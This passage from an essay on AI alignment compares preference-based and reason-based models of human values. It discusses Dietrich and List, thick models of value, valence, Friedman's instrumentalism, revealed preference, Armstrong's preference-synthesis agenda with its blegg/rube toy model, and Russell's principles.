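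Raters' labels hide such disagreement. If a designer asks about helpfulness itself, people can at least see the disagreement and argue about it, but she still has to decide what to do when they don't resolve it.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. Ana's choice between the original two jobs can illustrate these stages if we suppose that she cares about financial security, worthwhile work and friendship.

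1. **Evaluate.** Ana applies each value separately. Financial security favours the firm. Worthwhile work favours the charity, and so does friendship, because her friends live nearby. Each of these judgements takes some thought. To assess the charity's work, for instance, she has to find out whom it helps and whether they would manage without it.
2. **Commensurate.** She works out how the values compare in this situation. She needs £36,000 a year to cover her rent and debts, and decides that money beyond that matters little to her. Both salaries are high enough, so the other two values settle the matter and she prefers the charity.
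3. **Decide.** She turns the preference into a course of action, perhaps by getting the charity's offer in writing before she turns down the firm.

A minimum like Ana's £36,000 is one way to commensurate values. Another is strict priority, where the smallest gain in one value outweighs any gain in the others. People can also fail to commensurate their values. If the charity paid only £30,000, Ana might be unable to say whether its work made up for the loss of security. The two jobs are then unranked in the model, and she has to act without a preference, for example by asking for more time.

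A utility function could reproduce Ana's choices, including the effect of her £36,000 minimum, but it would not record why she set that minimum. An assistant would need to know the reason if her rent went up.

People do not go through these stages every time they act, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that they do. Someone who orders the same lunch every day may be reusing the result of an earlier decision. We can still understand her habit by her values, such as a wish to eat cheaply.

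A machine could in principle infer a person's values from their decisions by working backwards through the stages, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone carry too little information for this. They suggest taking the approximate meaning of words like "honest" from language models, which have learned it from human writing, and building it into a structured model of how people decide.

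### Reasons people invent afterwards

Ana's story assumes that her values produce her choice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Sotala quotes, argued in 2001 that moral reasoning "is usually a post hoc construction" that people produce after reaching a verdict. In one study, people read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret. Most condemned it immediately. Some cited the risk of birth defects, although the siblings in the story had used two kinds of contraception.

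If most reasons are like this, people who explain their preferences are offering a theory about themselves that may be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a reason can justify an action even if it did not cause the action. They want AI systems to act on whatever justifies people's choices, so they think reasons can still play this role.

This reply weakens the example of Ana and Omar, which was about prediction, because a reason that had no part in Ana's choice is a poor guide to her next one. The critics are left with a claim about what ought to guide an AI, which needs a separate argument. But Haidt also accepts that reasons can sometimes make a difference. He thinks that when people's intuitions conflict, they may go over a problem in private, looking at it from each side until one of them feels right. A difficult choice between jobs may well be like that, though a quick verdict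 on two chatbot answers probably isn't.

### Deriving preferences from properties

"Reasons" may sound too vague for a field that needs something a machine can compute. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have developed a formal theory that makes the idea precise. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, derive a person's preferences from the properties she treats as relevant and a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. In symbols:

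x ≽ y, given M, if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Here M is the set of properties she treats as relevant at the time, and ≥ is her weighing relation. She compares two options by listing the relevant properties of each and checking which list she ranks higher.

Their example is a choice among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The person weighs the combinations as follows:

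{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

The empty brackets stand for a cake with no relevant properties. This weighing produces a different ranking of the cakes for each set of relevant properties:

| Relevant properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | sweet healthy ≻ unsweet healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ unsweet unhealthy |
| Sweet only | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy ≻ unsweet healthy ~ unsweet unhealthy |
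| Healthy only | sweet healthy ~ unsweet healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ~ unsweet unhealthy |
| Neither | all four equal |

Someone is choosing between an unsweet healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one. When she considers both health and sweetness, she prefers the healthy cake. When she stops thinking about health, the healthy cake has no relevant properties left, so she prefers the sweet one. Her preference has reversed, although the way she weighs the properties against each other has stayed the same. Dietrich and List therefore regard this weighing as the stable fact about a person, and think her preferences vary with the properties she has in mind.

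The theory can also extend preferences to new options. Suppose that in the evening Ana treats taste and a good night's sleep as relevant, and takes tea over coffee, so {restful} > {tasty}. When only taste counts, she takes coffee, so {tasty} > { }. Someone now offers her decaffeinated coffee, which is both tasty and restful. If adding the same property to both sides never changes their order, {tasty} > { } implies {tasty, restful} > {restful}, and she will prefer the decaf to either of the others. We couldn't have inferred this from her ranking of tea over coffee alone. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) presents recombining properties in this way as a means of predicting choices in situations that nobody has observed. The condition about adding properties doesn't always hold, however, because the same property can improve one option and spoil another, as sweetness does with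 a pudding and a soup.

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can generate all of a person's rankings if and only if she meets two conditions, given a mild assumption about which sets of properties can count together:

- She is indifferent between options that have the same relevant properties.
- If further properties become relevant but neither of two options has them, her preference between the two does not change.

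Dietrich and List consider an apparent exception to the condition about further properties. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux and switches to the vegan one, although neither serves wine. They answer that something else must have become relevant too, such as whether the food is sophisticated. This may be right, but anyone can defend the condition against any counterexample by adding a hidden property, just as an economist can defend consistency by redescribing the options.

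The theory is therefore testable only if we limit what we may add. Dietrich and List show that one modest limit is enough. If at most three properties can be relevant at a time, an option can have only 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so someone ranking options on nine distinct levels would refute the theory. To make complete predictions, we also need hypotheses about which properties can count together, which situations make which properties count, and how the person weighs them.

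The theory also provides a vocabulary for criticising preferences. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which affect what a person prefers, from normative reasons, which affect what she ought to prefer. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason for a driver to slow down even if he never thinks about it. We can criticise him for ignoring a property that matters or for weighing it badly. The theory does not supply the standard for such criticism, and utilitarians and egoists could each add their own.

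The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes Dietrich and List's model but doubts that it explains reasons. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, he calls it a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory", an established method of scoring options by their properties. The model adds the idea that the relevant properties can change. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property relevant. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts would predict the same choice. To exclude that model, we have to say that a property is relevant only if it is the person's reason, and then we can't use relevance to explain what a reason is.

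Schwarz adds that the theory omits many ordinary reasons. Most people would say they carry an umbrella because it is raining. But it rains whether or not they carry one, so the rain doesn't make one outcome better than the other. They care about staying dry, and the rain is a reason because it affects how they can do that. An assistant would need to understand both kinds of reason, since someone who carries an umbrella for the rain will want to leave it at home when the sun comes out.

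### Giving values a structure

Dietrich and List allow any property to count as a reason. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, are more selective. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes, while the opening hours matter to her only as a means of eating there.

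Klingefjord and colleagues identify people's values by asking what they pay attention to when they make meaningful choices. They keep the criteria that a person regards as part of living well, and treat those she tends to use together as a single value. The resulting values are more specific than a word like "honesty", which can cover several of them. One person who values honesty may attend to the strength of her evidence, another to how her listener might misunderstand her, and another to whether her words match her feelings.

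They also ask people which of two values is wiser in a given situation. One value is wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that situation. For example, a manager who used to check that her criticism was blunt enough might learn to check that it helps the other person improve. The method still depends on comparisons, but people compare values instead of answers.

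Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line between instrumental criteria and others is somewhat vague. The greater difficulty is again that people may invent their reasons. In a trial with 500 Americans, a language model conducted the interviews and wrote up each value. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values of this kind are hard to fake, because only someone who lives by a value knows what it involves paying attention to. But a fluent interviewer could suggest a value that the person then accepts. Edelman and colleagues raise the same problem about long conversations between users and AI systems, where it becomes hard to tell what users would have said on their own from what they merely agreed to.

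*Full-Stack Alignment* generalises the approach by calling for "thick models of value", meaning any representation that specifies what form a value must take without specifying which values people should have. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. They describe several ways to set such rules. Researchers could accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, or only norms that a community actually practises. They could also ask whether a value remains useful across many people and situations, or whether it improves on earlier ones. Respect for one's listener, for instance, might improve on both honesty and tact by explaining when each should take priority.

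The main argument for such rules is that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice, including addiction, social pressure and passing fashions. Economists have tried to filter these out, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction or by asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that a ranking doesn't show which choices are addictive or how much information is enough. Anyone who applies the filter has to bring in a view of what is good for people, so Edelman and colleagues think it better to build that view into the model openly.

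The same reasoning applies to thick models, because someone has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to avoid imposing any one picture of a good life, but a rule about the form a value must take can still exclude some values. If researchers accept only values that people can justify to others, they may leave out a religious duty that a believer thinks needs no justification. The agreement among these sources is also less impressive than it looks, because they share authors. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman all helped to write *Full-Stack Alignment*, as did Zhi-Xuan and Franklin, who also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

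### Values in the brain

Other critics look for values in the processes that produce choices. Sotala objects that decision theorists treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and outputs a choice. He cites a test in which young children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule. An observer who took their choices at face value would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

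Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward a system receives now from the value of a situation, meaning the future reward the system can expect from it. He suggests that the brain estimates this value and stores the estimates as feelings attached to concepts. Someone who has often enjoyed her friends' company comes to feel warmly about friendship itself, and then values it for its own sake. On this account, human values are concepts that carry such feelings. Because a concept covers many situations, it can apply to new ones, unlike a list of past choices.

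Sotala acknowledges that his framework makes no novel predictions yet, and that it would not have predicted a finding that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Choosing which brain process to focus on is also a problem. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and each can occur without the other, as when an addict craves a drug he no longer enjoys. Sotala focuses on liking because it seems to him closer to what truly matters to people. This may be a good judgement about value, but it does not come from the neuroscience.

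Worley makes a simpler proposal, that values are valence, or how good or bad things feel. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, he draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2018 that valence is a single natural kind. Carruthers cites evidence that the brain uses valence as a common measure to compare very different options, adding up the good and bad features of each. Paracetamol, for instance, dulls grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, which suggests that they share a mechanism.

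Carruthers thinks that valence represents value. In his view, pain is a perception of something as bad, much as vision presents something as red. Worley reverses this. He thinks the brain constructs values out of valence, and that what people call their values is their experience of adding the signals up. In his formal model, several systems in the brain each respond to the world as the person perceives it, with signals v₁, v₂ and so on. A function A combines them into a single number:

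P(x) = A(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)), and x ≽ y if and only if P(x) ≥ P(y)

The result is a complete ranking of all possible states of the world, which Worley concedes no finite brain could compute. His model gives preferences a new source but still produces the same kind of ranking that the standard theory starts from.

One reader of the post objected that people don't try to maximise valence. Most of us would refuse to spend our lives on a drug that produced intense pleasure, although we might want it if we had grown up on it. On this view, valence trained our preferences, but they are not preferences for valence, and refusing the drug is a valid human preference. To learn about such preferences, we would have to study behaviour again. Worley answered that a detailed model of the brain would still help, because researchers could make weaker assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

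Charlie Steiner made a different objection in the comments on *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*. He agreed that the brain plausibly uses valence to rate most decisions, but denied that valence is the same thing as human values. When people talk about values, tastes or intentions, they are describing a whole person, and he thinks an AI should learn them at that level. Valence belongs to a lower level of description, like the voltages in a chess computer. An engineer who knew every voltage would still have to look at the board to understand why giving up the queen was a good move.

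Worley replied that both levels matter and that researchers also need to know how neurons give rise to what we recognise as values. That seems a reasonable research plan, but it does not answer Steiner. Even if valence causes people to value friendship, an AI that produced the valence signal without the friends would miss what those people value.

### Whether a new starting point only moves the problem

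A defender of preferences can often redescribe what critics call a reason as a preference between more detailed outcomes. On this account, Omar always preferred to live near his father, and the charity was only a means to that. When the firm changed its terms, his fundamental preferences stayed the same, and he learned of a better way to satisfy them. Expected utility theory can easily accommodate this.

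Dietrich and List accept that new information explains some changes of preference, but not all. If it explained every change, people would never need to protect themselves from their own later choices. Yet a man trying to stop drinking may stay out of a bar because he knows he would give in once inside. He expects wine's tempting properties to start influencing his choice there, though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine.

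But their theory still uses a ranking, because the weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. Dietrich and List leave the interpretation of this relation open. It may consist of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others, in which case preferences are still basic but concern more general things. Or it may consist of judgements that some combinations are better, in which case a person can have reasons for them and can be wrong, as the critics want. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether reasons or preferences come first.

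The deeper ranking may also be less consistent than the preferences it explains. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars: one fast and big, one fast and green, and one big and green. A buyer's ranking of single properties is circular, with speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. Every car has two of the three properties, so when all three count she never has to compare them singly, and her ranking of the cars can be transitive. When she attends to only two properties, her ranking at that moment is also transitive. An alignment researcher who replaced her preferences with her weighing of properties would be replacing a consistent ranking with an inconsistent one.

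Evidence about what underlies preferences can also be harder to get. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned Worley's agenda on this ground, saying he finds it much easier to model humans than the evolution that produced them. He also doubted that alignment requires a theory of values. He wrote that he considers his friends more or less aligned with him, even though he and they are confused about human values. Worley agreed that modelling the source of values is harder, but he pursues it because he expects easier methods to fail once an AI is powerful enough to exploit small errors in what it has learned.

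Preference-based methods still need a theory of what values are like. Edelman and colleagues point out that a researcher could ask for infinitely many comparisons, and needs such a theory to choose among them. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, she has to know to ask about situations where keeping a promise requires a sacrifice or telling the truth would hurt someone, rather than only about coffee and tea.

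Both approaches need assumptions, so the better test is how well each predicts people's judgements about new options. Researchers could fit a reason-based model and an ordinary reward model to the same set of choices, offer people something like the firm's remote job, and see which model better predicts what they say after thinking it over. The proposals described here have not reached that stage. Dietrich and List leave a detailed comparison with rival theories to later work, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical".

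## The case for preferences as a useful model or a real state of mind

Critics have not yet shown that models based on reasons predict people's judgements better than models based on preferences. Defenders of preferences also have two answers to the charge of positivism that don't depend on which models predict better. Instrumentalists say that a utility function is a tool, which can be useful even if nothing in a person's mind corresponds to it. Mentalists say that preferences are real states of mind and that behaviour is only evidence of them. An objection that defeats one of these answers may not defeat the other.

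### Friedman's billiard player

The best-known argument for instrumentalism in the social sciences comes from the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, as long as the theory correctly predicts what economists want it to explain. He was replying to critics who had complained that firms and consumers don't make the calculations that economic theory attributes to them.

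In a passage reproduced by the online magazine Evonomics, Friedman considers how to predict the shots of an expert billiard player. We could assume that the player judges every angle exactly, knows the formulas for how the balls will travel and works them out instantly. Nobody thinks real players do this, but Friedman trusted the predictions anyway, because someone who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert.

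Milton Friedman claimed that the most important theories have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions. According to IME's guide to his *Essays in Positive Economics*, where the claim appears, a good theory picks out the few factors that matter for prediction and ignores the rest, so it is bound to describe the world inaccurately. But inaccuracy alone doesn't make a theory good.

A designer of reward models could argue in the same way. She can use scores because they predict which answers people will prefer, without having to believe that raters carry a score for every answer in their heads. The charge of positivism then seems not to apply to her, since she does not claim that preferences are neutral observations or that values consist of them.

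The billiard example works partly because practice and competition weed out players who keep missing, but nothing similar weeds out raters who misjudge which of two political answers is fairer. A designer therefore has to check whether raters behave as if they were maximising a utility function, rather than assume that they do.

Scholars still disagree about whether Friedman was an instrumentalist. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds the essay ambiguous and inconsistent enough to support several positions, and rewrites it as a realist one. Hoyningen-Huene thinks the question is misguided and traces Friedman's remarks about unrealistic assumptions to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately simplified pictures of social life. Later economists have defended a similar view of preferences, whatever Friedman intended.

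### Economics without psychology

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer defended standard economics against researchers who wanted to revise it using data about the brain. They argued that economists use utility functions to describe choices, not brains, so brain data cannot refute an economic model. According to a 2015 blog post, *The Case For Mindless Economics, 10 years on*, they still accepted that economists often take inspiration from psychology when they build models.

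The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), agreed with the logic behind Gul and Pesendorfer's argument. If two fields study different things, results in one can't contradict results in the other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that they came close to separating economics from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes the more technical objection that standard economics contains claims that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, so economists must already be using other kinds of evidence.

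Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, alignment researchers can't easily use their defence. Gul and Pesendorfer regard improving people's lives as a job for therapists rather than economists. The designer of a personal assistant has a job closer to the therapist's, so she can't leave it to another field to work out what makes a user's life go well.

Other philosophers have defended revealed preference itself. A main objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who takes poison because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. If we inferred his preference from his choice alone, we would conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet, which is absurd.

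Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some psychology to meet this objection, but only to describe the options. Romeo, for example, thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet. If we describe his options that way, we can still treat his preference as a pattern in his choices. She calls this a "limited mentalism" and argues that it leaves the standard methods of revealed preference intact.

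Another objection is that if "Ana prefers coffee" means only that she tends to choose it, her preference can't explain why she chose coffee this morning. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can bring many facts under one pattern without identifying a cause. On this view, a single ranking of drinks could explain which ones Ana buys at the supermarket, orders in cafés and asks for at work.

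These replies make revealed preference a more coherent basis for economics, but they help an AI assistant less. Suppose Romeo asks an AI system for poison. A system that knows Juliet is only asleep should tell him so, because he would much rather live with her than die. But he never believed he had that choice, so it isn't among the choices he has actually made. The system would have to infer what he wants from what he says about Juliet and from what people in love are generally like.

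### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a more general account of how we can usefully attribute desires to things. To adopt it, we treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with the physical stance, from which we predict an object's behaviour using the laws of physics. The physical stance works well for planets, but it is much easier to predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, by assuming that it is trying to win.

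In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real to the extent that they capture patterns in behaviour that we would otherwise miss. An instrumentalist can describe agents as having beliefs and desires without accepting this claim.

Armstrong adapts the idea into a "preference stance", in which we treat something as having preferences without assuming it pursues them rationally. He thinks people do this using an ability to empathise that evolved for dealing with other people. They have also applied it where it doesn't belong, for example by explaining thunder as the anger of the god Thor. This explanation seems simpler than electromagnetism to someone who already has a human mind with which to imagine anger, but it would be far more complicated to anything without one.

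An AI might therefore predict everything people do without interpreting them the way we interpret one another. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent system could study all the evidence about people and conclude that they are fully rational, and that this conclusion "would not be wrong". The system would have taken a different stance from ours. If we want it to find the preferences we would attribute to people, we have to build in some of the assumptions we use.

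### Constructing a utility function

In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong set out a plan for turning one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions and methods.

Armstrong begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons that a person makes within her own mental model of a situation, usually between two possibilities that differ in one respect. If Ana avoids an alley because she imagines being mugged there, her partial preference is for not being mugged, all else being equal. Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person holds it. Because Armstrong looks inside her mental model, he doesn't have to define her preferences by her behaviour. He admits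 that counting these comparisons as her preferences is an assumption that others can reject.

At any given moment, Ana is thinking about very little of what she cares about, so the AI has to consider how she would answer various questions. The questions must be short and ordinary, because a long or loaded one could create a preference she didn't have before. Armstrong also gives less weight to her answers about extreme situations, such as what people should do if plants were conscious.

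The AI must then connect a person's thoughts to things in the world. Armstrong suggests using the associations people have with concepts. Someone who prefers "natural" products may associate them with health, tradition and low pollution. These ideas are easier to apply to an unfamiliar technology than naturalness is.

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to new cases. Ana's fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The AI puts the extended preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong expects that conflicting preferences will usually allow a compromise. He treats preferences about one's own identity separately, because they seem more fragile. Wanting to understand black holes, for instance, differs from wanting somebody to understand them. He suggests combining identity preferences with a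 formula that gives most weight to whichever is least satisfied.

People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. If Ana wishes she were more generous, the AI gives more weight to her generous preferences and less to her selfish ones. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong preference, so a vague wish to be impartial would not cancel her love for her sister. Other meta-preferences are about the method itself. For example, a philosopher might want simple principles to count for more, and the AI would adjust its calculations accordingly.

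The procedure corrects some mistakes. If a woman wants to date someone because she thinks the relationship will make her happy and respected, the AI records her desires for happiness and respect. If she is wrong about that, the AI would steer her away from the relationship. But the procedure does not correct cruelty, and Armstrong says that an evil person's utility function will be evil. So it doesn't solve the problem of the spiteful colleague, unless she also wishes she were less spiteful.

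Armstrong knows that people's preferences don't naturally form a utility function. He wants one because he expects people and machines to become able to modify themselves, and he thinks utility functions are more likely than other kinds of preference to survive self-modification unchanged. He would rather start with an acceptable function than wait for people's preferences to drift into a stable form.

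Armstrong also doesn't claim that the procedure would discover a person's true values. Designers could make many of its choices differently, and he aims only for a result that is good enough and avoids disaster. One reader of the agenda argued in a comment that the utility function exists in the AI's model of the person, not in the person. On this view, a human body is a collection of atoms, and it has preferences only when someone describes it in less detail. Once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" against which the AI could check its answer. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

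Armstrong gives probably the fullest instrumentalist answer to the charge of positivism. He does not treat preferences as neutral data, and he tries to state the assumptions he uses to identify them. But if there are no actual preferences to check the function against, we need another way to tell whether it is good enough. He suggests that people could judge the result by wider considerations that are hard to express in the function. In that case, the function is not what ultimately makes an outcome worth pursuing.

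### Bleggs and rubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's procedure to an imaginary robot. The robot's job is to sort blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes, as they arrive on a conveyor belt. It has a collection of overlapping preferences about where each object should go:

| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
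| Correct bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |

No utility function can match all three of these weights for rubes. Moving a rube from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12, and moving it from the floor to the correct bin is worth another 12, but the robot values the whole move at 20 rather than 24.

*Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives a way to find the closest fit. For each preference, we take the difference between its weight and the gap in utility that the function assigns, and square it. We multiply the result by the weight, so that stronger preferences count for more, and choose the function with the smallest total. Let the floor have a utility of 0, the correct bin a and the wrong bin −a. For rubes we then minimise:

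20(2a − 20)² + 12(a − 12)² + 12(a − 12)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 80(2a − 20) + 48(a − 12) = 0, so the robot gets a = 2176 / 208, or about 10.46, for a correctly placed rube. The same calculation gives 8.60 for a correctly placed blegg.

The conveyor belt is harder to handle because the robot dislikes seeing objects move along it but has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else. The procedure has to compare the two, so it sets their average values equal. It therefore treats a blegg at some points on the belt as better than a blegg on the floor, a preference the robot never expressed.

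Armstrong now gives the robot two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. The preferences about the belt have weights of 2 and 1, so this removes them and the odd values disappear. The second, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. It lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1. With the new weights, rubes are worth 9.84 and bleggs 9.22, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.86 to 0.62.

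Another meta-preference is to trust a preference less if its weight changes when someone rephrases the question. Following this fully would give 9.00 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. How far the final function moves towards those numbers depends on how much weight the designer gives to the standard method, which the robot's preferences alone don't determine.

Then purple objects begin to arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a rube, or put intermediate cases in two spare bins. A purple icosahedron, a roughly round solid with twenty flat faces, is even harder to classify. Armstrong's robot associates rubes strongly with sharp edges, so it treats the icosahedron as more like a rube, but a robot with different associations could have treated it as more like a blegg.

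The toy model makes the procedure precise enough to criticise, and shows that meta-preferences can remove some of its odd results. But Armstrong supplies the robot's preferences and their weights, and assumes that the robot's concepts already match the world. These would be the hardest parts with people. He also describes what he expects machine learning to do in the example, but doesn't train a real system. By September 2022 he was working at the company Aligned AI on concept extrapolation, the topic of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). This is the problem of extending a concept to cases unlike the ones a system learned it from, as the robot had to do with the icosahedron.

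### Optimising where nobody has tested

Friedman's test requires a theory to predict only what economists want it to explain. This is a serious problem for instrumentalists in alignment, because a system that optimises a utility function may take people into situations where nobody has tested that function.

Suppose an assistant has seen Ana choose between coffees with zero, one and two teaspoons of sugar. She always takes the sweeter one. The assistant concludes that her utility from s teaspoons is s. In fact it is 4s − s², which gives 0, 3 and 4 for the cups she has tried. The two functions rank these cups the same, so the assistant has predicted every choice correctly. If it can add up to ten teaspoons, it will add ten, and her actual utility will be 40 − 100 = −60.

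A café owner who used the same function to predict sales of ordinary coffee would do well, because errors far from the data wouldn't affect those predictions. The assistant does badly because it searches for the option with the highest score, and so ends up where the function most overestimates her enjoyment. The harder a system optimises, the further it may move from the data.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that human values make sense only at a certain level of description, above biology but below statistics about whole populations. This is a problem for Armstrong's plan because an AI trained only to predict will tend to use a lower level, where it can be more accurate. The difference might not matter today, but someone who values her health might later be happy to become a cyborg, and a system that had learned to preserve her organs would try to prevent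 it.

In the discussion, another reader replied that all machine learning depends on generalising to new cases, so better machine learning might solve the problem. A system could look for several reasonable ways to extend what it had learned, construct examples where these give different answers, and ask people about those examples. In the sugar example, it would offer Ana a cup with four teaspoons before making one with ten. The author answered that people are themselves unreliable judges of situations far from everyday life. Both points seem right. Asking works for sugar because Ana can taste the coffee and a mistake does little harm, but it works less well for an irreversible decision about the distant future.

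Armstrong instead argues that if an outcome is clearly terrible by people's own standards, a highly intelligent AI will understand this too. It would not, for example, end all human contact merely because people dislike pain and relationships are sometimes painful. A commenter objected that a separate procedure constructs the utility function, so the AI's intelligence can't repair a faulty one. Armstrong replied that he meant an AI that uses its intelligence to approximate the ideal version of that procedure. His argument therefore assumes that the ideal version is sound, and it covers only disasters that people would recognise.

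An instrumentalist can respond by limiting how hard a system optimises, or by requiring it to check with people before doing anything unfamiliar. These are sensible precautions, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake when the model conflicts with the person's own view. A mentalist can say the model is mistaken if it misrepresents what the person prefers.

### Preferences as real states

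In reply to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac argued that preferences are real even though modelling them involves arbitrary choices. We can represent temperatures by many different numbers, and could even use lower numbers for hotter things, but some things would still be hotter than others. In the same way, many utility functions might represent Veedrac's preferences, but anyone who denied that Veedrac preferred a happy life to one of pure agony would be factually wrong.

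Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any one objective set of preferences in people. He thought it was enough that people could use empathy and self-reflection to say, to some extent, what they prefer. Philosophers who side with Veedrac have tried to say more precisely what kind of state a preference is.

Hausman argues that preferences are total, subjective, comparative evaluations. To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, taking into account everything one considers relevant. A preference therefore differs from a feeling of liking. If Ana enjoys coffee more but judges tea better overall, she prefers tea in Hausman's sense. A preference also differs from a choice, because preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Romeo preferred life with Juliet to death, but he took the poison because he falsely believed she was dead.

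Dietrich and List defend this kind of realism in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories need them. Economists can use choices as evidence about preferences without defining preferences as choices, just as physicists use tracks in a detector as evidence about electrons without defining electrons as tracks. Dietrich and List also reject the idea that economists should replace preferences with brain processes. They think explanations based on what people want and believe can succeed in their own right.

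Mentalism is a direct reply to the charge of positivism. Mentalists accept things that nobody can observe if a good theory requires them, whereas the positivists distrusted talk about such things.

Decision theory does not depend on positivism either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz's textbook, points out that the positivists' critics still had to explain what makes it correct to assign one utility rather than another. Ordinary measurement raises similar questions. A pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, and neither number is part of the pencil. The numbers represent real relations between lengths, such as an arm being four times as long as the pencil, which hold in any unit. The methods of Ramsey and von Neumann similarly show which facts about a person's preferences utilities represent. Someone who thinks desires are inner causes of behaviour can use these methods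 just as a behaviourist can.

But representing a person's preferences is not the same as identifying her state of mind. Schwarz separates the mathematical theorem, that some utility function represents her preferences, from the further claim that this is her true utility function. The theorem doesn't prove the further claim, so mentalists need other grounds for it, such as how well it explains what she does.

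Schwarz also distinguishes how a person currently ranks two things from which she would choose if offered the choice. Suppose she wants peace in Syria and would also like to play the piano. To choose between the two, she would have to believe that she could bring about peace in Syria. Her other beliefs would then be very different, and her ranking might be too. Her choice in that situation is therefore an imperfect guide to what she prefers now.

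The comparison with electrons also supports an objection to mentalism. Physicists believe in electrons partly because very different methods of measuring their charge give the same answer. Methods of measuring preferences often disagree, as choices and ratings sometimes do. A mentalist could reply that some of these measurements are poor, or that the person has no settled preference in such cases. The second reply seems right for many hasty or unfamiliar comparisons. It still allows for real preferences in clear cases, like Veedrac's preference for happiness over agony, but it means alignment researchers can't assume that every label they collect reflects a real preference.

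### Russell's three principles

Russell's proposal for beneficial machines is one of the most influential attempts to make human preferences the aim of AI. Under its three principles, a machine's only aim is to realise those preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

The principle about behaviour differs from revealed preference, though the two look similar. Behaviour can be our only source of information about preferences without being the same thing as those preferences, just as smoke can be our only source of information about a fire beyond a hill.

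In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses "preferences" to mean more than choices. He imagines showing a person two films, each depicting in detail a future life she might lead. Her preference is for the life she would rather have. Such a preference covers everything she might care about, and resembles Hausman's total evaluation more than Samuelson's lists of purchases.

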